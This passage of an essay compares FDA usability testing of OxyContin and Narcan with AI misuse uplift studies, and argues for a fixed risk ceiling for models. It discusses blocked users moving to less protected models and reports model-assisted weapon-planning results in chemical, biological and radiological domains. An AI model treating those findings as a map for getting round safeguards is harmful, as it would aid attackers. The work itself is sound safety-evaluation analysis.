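Two FDA advisory committees reviewed the studies together in September 2020 and voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new version had reduced abuse by routes other than swallowing. Only two members thought it had reduced overall abuse, and one thought it had reduced overdoses. Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse* reports that FDA considered it unclear whether the change had produced a net public health benefit.

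Even the favourable vote was based on moderate evidence. While the new version was reaching the market, authorities were closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely, and more treatment centres were opening. Opioid prescriptions in the United States fell by 41% between 2012 and 2019. Some doctors may have switched only their riskier patients to the new tablets, and some patients may have chosen a different opioid. Comparison drugs help account for the nationwide changes, but they help less with these choices by doctors and patients.

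The label's narrow claim about snorting and injection has held up reasonably well. But the new tablet did nothing to stop people from swallowing several at once. FDA describes this as the most common form of abuse and says these technologies had not yet been shown to deter it. Some committee members worried that people who had injected or snorted the drug would start swallowing it instead.

Others may have moved to heroin. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* summarises a study by Cicero and colleagues of people entering treatment for opioid dependence between July 2009 and March 2012. After the change, a smaller share of them used the long-acting prescription drug and a larger share used heroin. This is consistent with the new tablet leading people to switch to heroin, but doesn't prove it. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*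 describes the causal research as limited and its findings as mixed, and cites studies in which the switch to heroin began before 2010.

FDA had warned in its 2015 guidance that blocking one route of abuse could shift people to a riskier one. A product that people can't snort but can still inject might cause more infections than the product it replaced. Makers should therefore consider all known routes, and whether the one they are blocking accounts for enough of the abuse to matter.

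### Where blocked users go next

People who can't get help from one AI model can try another, and the developer of the first model may count their departure as a success. Imagine that 100 people seek help with a harmful sequence and 20 of them finish it. The developer then adds a safeguard, with these invented results:

| What people do after the safeguard | People | Success rate | Number who finish |
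|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Move to a less protected model | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Carry on with only a search engine | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 14% | 14 |

The developer's records would show 70% fewer people seeking this kind of help and 85% fewer finishing with its model, from 20 to 3. But the number who finish by any means has fallen by only 30%.

An ordinary uplift study can't show this shift, because participants have either the model under test or no AI. Researchers could add two arms with access to every public AI model. One would also get the model under test with its safeguards, and the other would get it without them. If both arms did equally well, the safeguards would have made little difference to what people could achieve, however often that model refused.

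## Explaining failures and judging the risk that remains

After a validation test, the device maker has recordings, observers' notes and a list of things that went wrong. It has to work out why each problem happened, then decide whether to change the device or sell it as it is. Researchers who run uplift studies also need to explain failures, because a failure that looks reassuring may come from a flaw in the study or from a weakness in the current model that the next one won't have.

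### From an error to its cause

The manufacturer sets out in the test plan how observers will identify and record use errors. FDA wants observers to note repeated attempts and signs of confusion as well as errors and close calls. Someone who gets a setting right on the third try in a quiet test room might get it wrong on a busy ward.

The interview afterwards starts with broad questions, such as what the participant thought of the device and whether anything was confusing. The interviewer then goes through the critical tasks and asks what happened at each error. These questions should be open and neutral, and knowledge questions should be neutral too. "Did the small print confuse you?" invites the participant to say yes, and the maker may then enlarge the print when the wording caused the error.

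Some participants make errors without noticing. According to FDA, it is more common for a participant to make no errors on critical tasks but point out something confusing that could have caused an error.

In a hypothetical example from FDA, three people testing an infusion pump start to purge the line (flush it with fluid) while it is still attached to the patient. Observers see the error but can't tell why it happened. In the interviews, all three say that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no error mention the same problem, and all five suggest improvements. The maker redesigns the screen and runs another test, in which nobody makes the error, reports confusion or has a new problem.

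The interviews raised the number of people known to have had trouble from three to five and showed the maker what to change. With only a count of errors, the maker might have added a warning to the manual instead.

Errors that look alike can need different remedies. In another of FDA's examples, some users enter incomplete patient data because someone interrupted them, and an alert about empty fields would help. Others enter the patient's weight in pounds when the device expects kilograms. For a 70-kilogram patient, they would enter about 154, and a dose calculated from that entry would be 2.2 times the correct dose. An alert about empty fields wouldn't catch this error because the field is filled in.

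### Errors that the test produced

Some errors happen only because the test is artificial. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because he doesn't expect a test to use expired parts. The manufacturer can call this error a test artefact and leave the design unchanged.

A maker could easily overuse the explanation that a failure was an artefact of the test, since it lets the maker blame the test for a fault in the product. FDA therefore warns that if an analysis finds many artefacts, the test conditions may have distorted people's behaviour, and the maker may need to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

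### When the maker can stop

FDA accepts that no device can be free of risk. If serious use errors persist in the validation test, the maker has to show that it can't practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The August 2026 revision seems to have left this approach unchanged.

FDA's example of an acceptable residual risk involves a blood glucose meter. Several participants prick a finger without cleaning it first. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but one explanation is "that's just not how I do it." The instructions are already clear, and adding more would probably not change this behavior. FDA would accept the remaining risk because the benefit of measuring blood sugar outweighs the risk of infection.

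The root cause also affects whether the risk is residual. If the same people had skipped the wipe because they hadn't noticed the warning, the risk would not yet have been residual, because the maker could have made the warning more prominent.

### The naloxone spray

The case of Narcan, a naloxone nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, shows how much judgement this takes. In 2022 Emergent BioSolutions applied to sell the spray without a prescription. The spray was the same as the prescription version, but the packaging was new, so the company had to show that untrained people could use it by following the instructions on the box. FDA (2023) describes the study in a briefing for its outside advisers.

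The study had 71 participants, including teenagers and people who use opioids. Three only described what they would do. The other 68 treated a manikin as if it were a relative who had overdosed. The directions had five steps: check the person, give a dose, call 911, wait two to three minutes and repeat if necessary, and stay until help arrives. The table gives the results for the middle three steps. The last column is calculated with 68 as the total.

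| Step | Use errors | Close calls | Difficulties | Share without a use error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first dose | 5 | 2 | 9 | 93% |
| Call 911 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 85% |
| Wait, then give more if needed | 12 | 0 | 0 | 82% |

Emergent first reported only whether each action was correct, acceptable or incorrect, and compared the percentages with targets. FDA replied that such studies generally aren't meant to be judged that way, and asked Emergent to report the close calls, the difficulties and the causes of every error.

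The failures appeared to come from the layout of the instructions on the box. Steps 1 and 2 were on a side panel and steps 3 to 5 were on the back, so several people turned to the back and started with step 3. One person put the nozzle in the manikin's nostril but took another 45 seconds to find the instruction to press the plunger. That was only a close call, but in a real overdose the patient would have gone 45 seconds longer without the drug.

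Emergent attributed many of the errors to the artificial setting. This is convincing for a teenager who said she hadn't known whether she was supposed to give the dose for real, but less so for one who held the spray upside down and said the instructions didn't show which way it went. Most of the 12 errors in the last row came from people who didn't wait long enough or mention the wait. Emergent thought they had largely taken it as understood, but one of them said, "Just missed a step." In another case, a teenager squeezed the device without pressing the plunger, and the interviewer never found out why. Emergent argued that no remedy was necessary because only one person had done this, but that doesn't show the error is harmless.

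FDA also criticised the study for making success too easy. Participants had unlimited time to read the box first. The interviewer told them to use the directions and invited them to describe what they were doing. Nobody aged 10 to 14 took part, although children that young might have to use the spray.

After the study, Emergent swapped the panels without testing the new arrangement. FDA worried that people would now overlook the later steps. At the advisers' meeting that February, the company presented a third version, with all five steps on one panel. According to Citeline's *Green Light For First OTC Naloxone In US*, Emergent hadn't tested that version in the study either.

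The advisers still voted 19 to 0 that the benefits justified sale without a prescription. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023) records that they thought the study design "less than optimal" and would have preferred another test, but didn't want to delay the product for it. FDA then approved the spray on schedule.

This departs from the usual rule that a maker must test its remedy, but the decision seems right. Opioid overdoses killed 80,926 people in the United States in 2021. The drug had a long safety record, and several advisers agreed that it does no harm to someone who is unconscious for another reason. A badly used spray could delay a call for help, but most people who need the spray would be worse off without it. FDA's other test for residual risk fits less well, because Emergent hadn't shown that it couldn't reduce the errors further, and a better box was clearly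 practicable. The benefits were large enough that the advisers didn't want to wait for proof.

### What a pass mark would have done

If FDA had required 90% of participants to complete each step without a use error, the spray would have passed on giving the first dose and failed on the other two steps. But an error in giving the first dose can leave the person without any drug, whereas many of the other errors were mild, such as calling 911 too early or giving a second dose too soon. FDA would have rejected the device over the less dangerous errors while accepting the more dangerous ones. The pass mark would also have left out the seven close calls and nine difficulties, some of which gave the clearest evidence of what was wrong with the box.

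FDA does use numerical targets when the question is how many people understand something. In 2018 it tested a model naloxone label on 710 people. For the instruction to call 911 immediately, FDA had decided in advance that the lower end of the confidence interval should reach 90%. In the test, 90.3% of people understood the instruction, but the lower end was 87.9%, so the label narrowly missed the target. A study of that size can give a meaningful overall rate, but results still differed widely between people with normal literacy (94.7%) and those with limited literacy (81.4%).

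Without a pass mark, the outcome depends more on who is judging. FDA and Emergent looked at the same sessions and disagreed about which errors the box caused. The advisers couldn't agree on whether calling 911 first was an error. One thought it might be a good first step, since the operator could explain how to use the spray, and another pointed out that waiting for an answer could delay the drug. The case shows that a maker's list of root causes is partly opinion, but it doesn't measure how far neutral observers would differ, because Emergent had a commercial interest in mild explanations.

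Researchers can reduce this problem by having two people analyse the recordings separately before comparing notes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends using several independent observers in uplift studies to reduce the effect of any one person's biases and avoid missing important events.

Experience after a product goes on sale can correct some misjudgements, but it rarely shows how often users make errors. FDA's database of reported problems can't show how common a medication error is, because many go unreported and a report doesn't prove that the product was to blame. Sales figures don't help much either, because people buy naloxone for emergencies that may never come. FDA estimates that manufacturers sold about 5.2 million naloxone nasal sprays to healthcare settings in 2021, up from 1.1 million in 2017, but nobody knows how many were used.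 Reports from the field reassured FDA that the spray mechanism was reliable, but they couldn't show whether people would understand a box that wasn't yet on sale.

So FDA's choice is fairly sound for this kind of test. With 68 people, a percentage would have been imprecise as well as misleading, and the company needed to know the causes to improve the box. The drawback is that someone outside the company has to check its explanations.

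### Records of failure in an uplift study

An uplift study needs a success rate because the question is how much the model changes it. But researchers should also record where participants failed, where the model misled them, and where it helped them recover from a mistake.

The same success rate can imply different risks, depending on why people failed. In a hypothetical study, 8 of 40 people in the control arm complete a surrogate task, compared with 12 of 40 with the AI model, a success ratio of 1.5. Of the 28 who failed with the model, 10 had followed a wrong answer from it. If the next model gets that answer right and half of those 10 then succeed, successes rise to 17 and the ratio to 2.1. If all 28 had failed because they lacked the manual skill, a model with better answers might not have raised the success rate.

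A device maker looks for the root cause of a failure in order to remove it, but in a misuse study the cause is an obstacle that protects people, and researchers need to know how long it will last. The imaginary red button in the Los Alamos pilot, for example, seemed to disappear with a different model.

Close calls also have a different meaning in uplift studies. A nurse who notices a wrong dose and corrects it keeps the patient safe, whereas when a participant ruins a sample, asks the model what went wrong and then succeeds, the recovery is the dangerous part. The developer can also learn from it which kind of help to restrict. Researchers should also record participants who nearly finished, since someone who ran out of time an hour before the end may be better evidence of danger than someone who gave up on the first day.

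Researchers should look harder for test artefacts in an uplift study than in a device test. A device maker wants to attribute failures to artefacts, so FDA has reason to check each excuse, but an AI developer welcomes failures and has little reason to look for artefacts among them. If 12 of 40 people succeed and another 6 fail because a reagent was missing, the measured success rate is 30%, but it could have been up to 45%. Researchers should report that range and look for artefacts just as carefully in the control arm.

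### Why the records can't prove that the model helped

Suppose the logs show that a participant made a mistake, asked the model about it and then corrected it. The correction may have depended on the model, but the participant might also have found the answer with a search engine or noticed the mistake later without help. Asking the participant doesn't settle this, because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

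Comparing recoveries between the arms helps, but the model may also affect who makes a mistake, which can bias the comparison. Suppose 12 of 20 people with the model recover from a mistake, compared with 9 of 20 without it. If the model prevented the easy-to-fix mistakes, the remaining ones in the AI arm would be harder to correct, and the comparison would understate how much the model helps.

Researchers could get around this by giving every participant a harmless sample with the same known fault at a set point, then counting how many people in each arm found and corrected it. They could also let everyone in the AI arm use the model but randomly switch off its help with troubleshooting for half of them. If that half did much worse, the cause would be fairly clear. The records from a first study are most useful for choosing which kinds of help to test in this way.

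### How AI developers have judged their results

Developers have summarised their studies in ways that are hard to compare. The table's entries come from a review of earlier work by Gupta and colleagues.

| Developer's study | People | Summary of the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, biological | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift, not significant after correction for several tests |
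| Anthropic, 2024, mixed | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025, biological laboratory work | 8 | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025, mainly biological planning | 8 to 10 in each condition | 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Amazon, 2025, biological | 3 specialists scoring 120 prompts | Below the company's threshold |

(The review is second-hand and not wholly consistent. Its text describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's early assessments as lacking control groups, but its table lists them as controlled trials.)

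Anthropic has released several generations of models since its planning trial, but the trial still shows how much depends on the choice of threshold. A rule that allowed any ratio below 5, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, would have passed both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A rule that forbade a doubling would have stopped only Opus 4. With 8 to 10 people per condition, one or two unusually good participants could have moved either model across a threshold.

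The ratio for Opus 4 could mean a rise from 4% to about 10%, which would be within a ten-point limit, or from 20% to about 51%, which would be about three times the limit.

The companies' policies also differ on the baseline for comparison. Amazon assesses what a model adds to publicly available research and tools. Meta's baseline also includes existing AI models, so uplift that builds up over several releases could go unnoticed.

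### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a framework intended to settle such choices in advance. It specifies who takes part, which parts of an attack the plans must cover and how experts score the plans. There were 527 participants in three groups. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Another group wrote plans only without the model, and the third group wrote them only with it. Facilitators removed remarks that would have shown whether the model had helped with a plan.

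At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime scored every plan. Another expert joined them if two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or if two likelihood estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Likelihood estimates could therefore differ by 29 percentage points without anyone checking why, even though a rise of 10 percentage points counts as material. Averaging over dozens of plans removes much of this noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that the experts share.

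The researchers use a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare plans written from scratch. It ranks all the scores together to test whether plans written with the model rank higher than chance would explain. For revised plans, they use a signed-rank test, which is based on the size and direction of each person's change between the two days. They then apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 25 comparisons, for example, the threshold for a P value drops from 0.05 to 0.002.

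The main criterion requires a significant rise of at least a tenth of the scale in both kinds of comparison. The other criteria concern how well the model teaches and how likely the plans are to work. The table gives the results for three of the four domains, with thresholds in brackets.

| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes |
| Instruction rated expert-level or better (at least 10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% |
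| Plans with interactive technical instruction (over 70%) | 97.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model provides uplift in a domain only if it exceeds every criterion, which happened only for the radiological plans. But they also recommend safeguards and a retest wherever a model exceeds any supporting threshold. The model exceeded both thresholds for instruction in every domain, so that advice would apply to all the domains. A developer adopting the framework would have to decide which rule to follow.

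### How the rule handles doubt

Most of the framework's choices make a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely. If each of the two comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they were independent, the chance of both detecting it would be only 64%. The correction for multiple comparisons makes detection harder still. A non-inferiority test would tend to make missed dangers less likely and false alarms more likely.

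One flaw could instead exaggerate the model's effect. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the second-day improvement may have come from the extra hours. Requiring uplift in new plans as well reduces this problem, but the figures for revised plans can't isolate the model's contribution.

The estimated chances of success come from plans written with the model, and the framework compares these estimates with past attacks, not with the control group. The estimates can't measure uplift, because plans written without the model might have exceeded the same thresholds.

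The evidence behind those thresholds is also thin. The 7% threshold for delivering a radiological weapon comes from 3 of 42 known plots, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The experts' estimate of 23% is above that range. The threshold for biological mass casualties is 4% because 4 of 89 plots caused at least ten casualties, but none caused the 100 that the study's scenarios required.

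The experts' estimates also differ from the historical record. For the chemical plans, the technical experts gave an 11% chance of delivery and an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every attack carried out would cause mass casualties. In the historical data, 214 chemical plots led to the use of an agent, and 11 of those, or about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. Part of the difference may be that the study's scenarios aimed at mass casualties, while many real plots did not.

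The two groups of experts also disagreed widely about the same plans. For biological mass casualties, the technical experts' average was 2.6% and the other specialists' was 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold. The average of the two, about 11%, would have been above it. The method of combining opinions therefore decided the result on this criterion, but it didn't change the overall conclusion, because the biological plans would still have failed other criteria.

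To fix the radiological problem, the developer added targeted training data and updated its content filter. Some of the improvement on retesting could be due to chance. If a model's true effect is exactly at the limit, about half of all studies will measure it as too high, and half of the retests will then measure it as acceptable even if nobody has changed the model. The developer should therefore make the retest at least as large as the first study and report how much the measured effect fell.

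### A fixed threshold or as little risk as practicable

FDA's approach to residual risk can lead to the opposite decision from a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is a rise of ten percentage points in the success rate.

| | Before new safeguards | After all practicable safeguards | Fixed threshold | As low as practicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% to 9% | 5% to 6% | Acceptable without safeguards | Must add safeguards |
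| Model B | 5% to 40% | 5% to 25% | Unacceptable even with safeguards | May be acceptable if the benefits are large |

Model A's case is the best argument for FDA's approach. No level of help with serious violence is known to be harmless, so a developer that can easily remove most of it should do so, whether its model is above or below the threshold. A fixed threshold gives a developer already below it no reason to do this. It also makes numbers that may come from three past plots or ten volunteers seem precise, and developers can learn to design studies whose results fall just below it.

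As Model B shows, relying on practicability alone could permit a very dangerous model because nobody knows how to make it safer. The patient who bears a medical device's risk usually also gets the treatment, but the victims of an attack might never have used the model, and they had no say in whether its benefits were worth the danger. The possible harm is also far larger than one patient's injury.

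"Practicable" is hard to define for an AI model as well. A developer can always reduce the risk by delaying a release or limiting it to vetted users, so the word has to mean practicable at an acceptable cost, and the developer bears that cost. FDA reviewers can challenge a device maker who says nothing more is possible, as they challenged Emergent's explanations. A developer that judges its own model under commercial pressure has no such reviewer. A threshold published before the study at least lets outsiders see whether the developer kept to it.

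For misuse, the better rule is to set a fixed upper limit on risk and require the developer to reduce whatever risk remains below it. The limit should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, as in a non-inferiority study. Below the limit, the developer should use the records of recoveries and near-successes to find the help that mattered most, and either remove it or explain to an independent reviewer why it can't. Model A would then get its safeguards, and the developer would have to withhold model B or restrict access to it until it had better safeguards.
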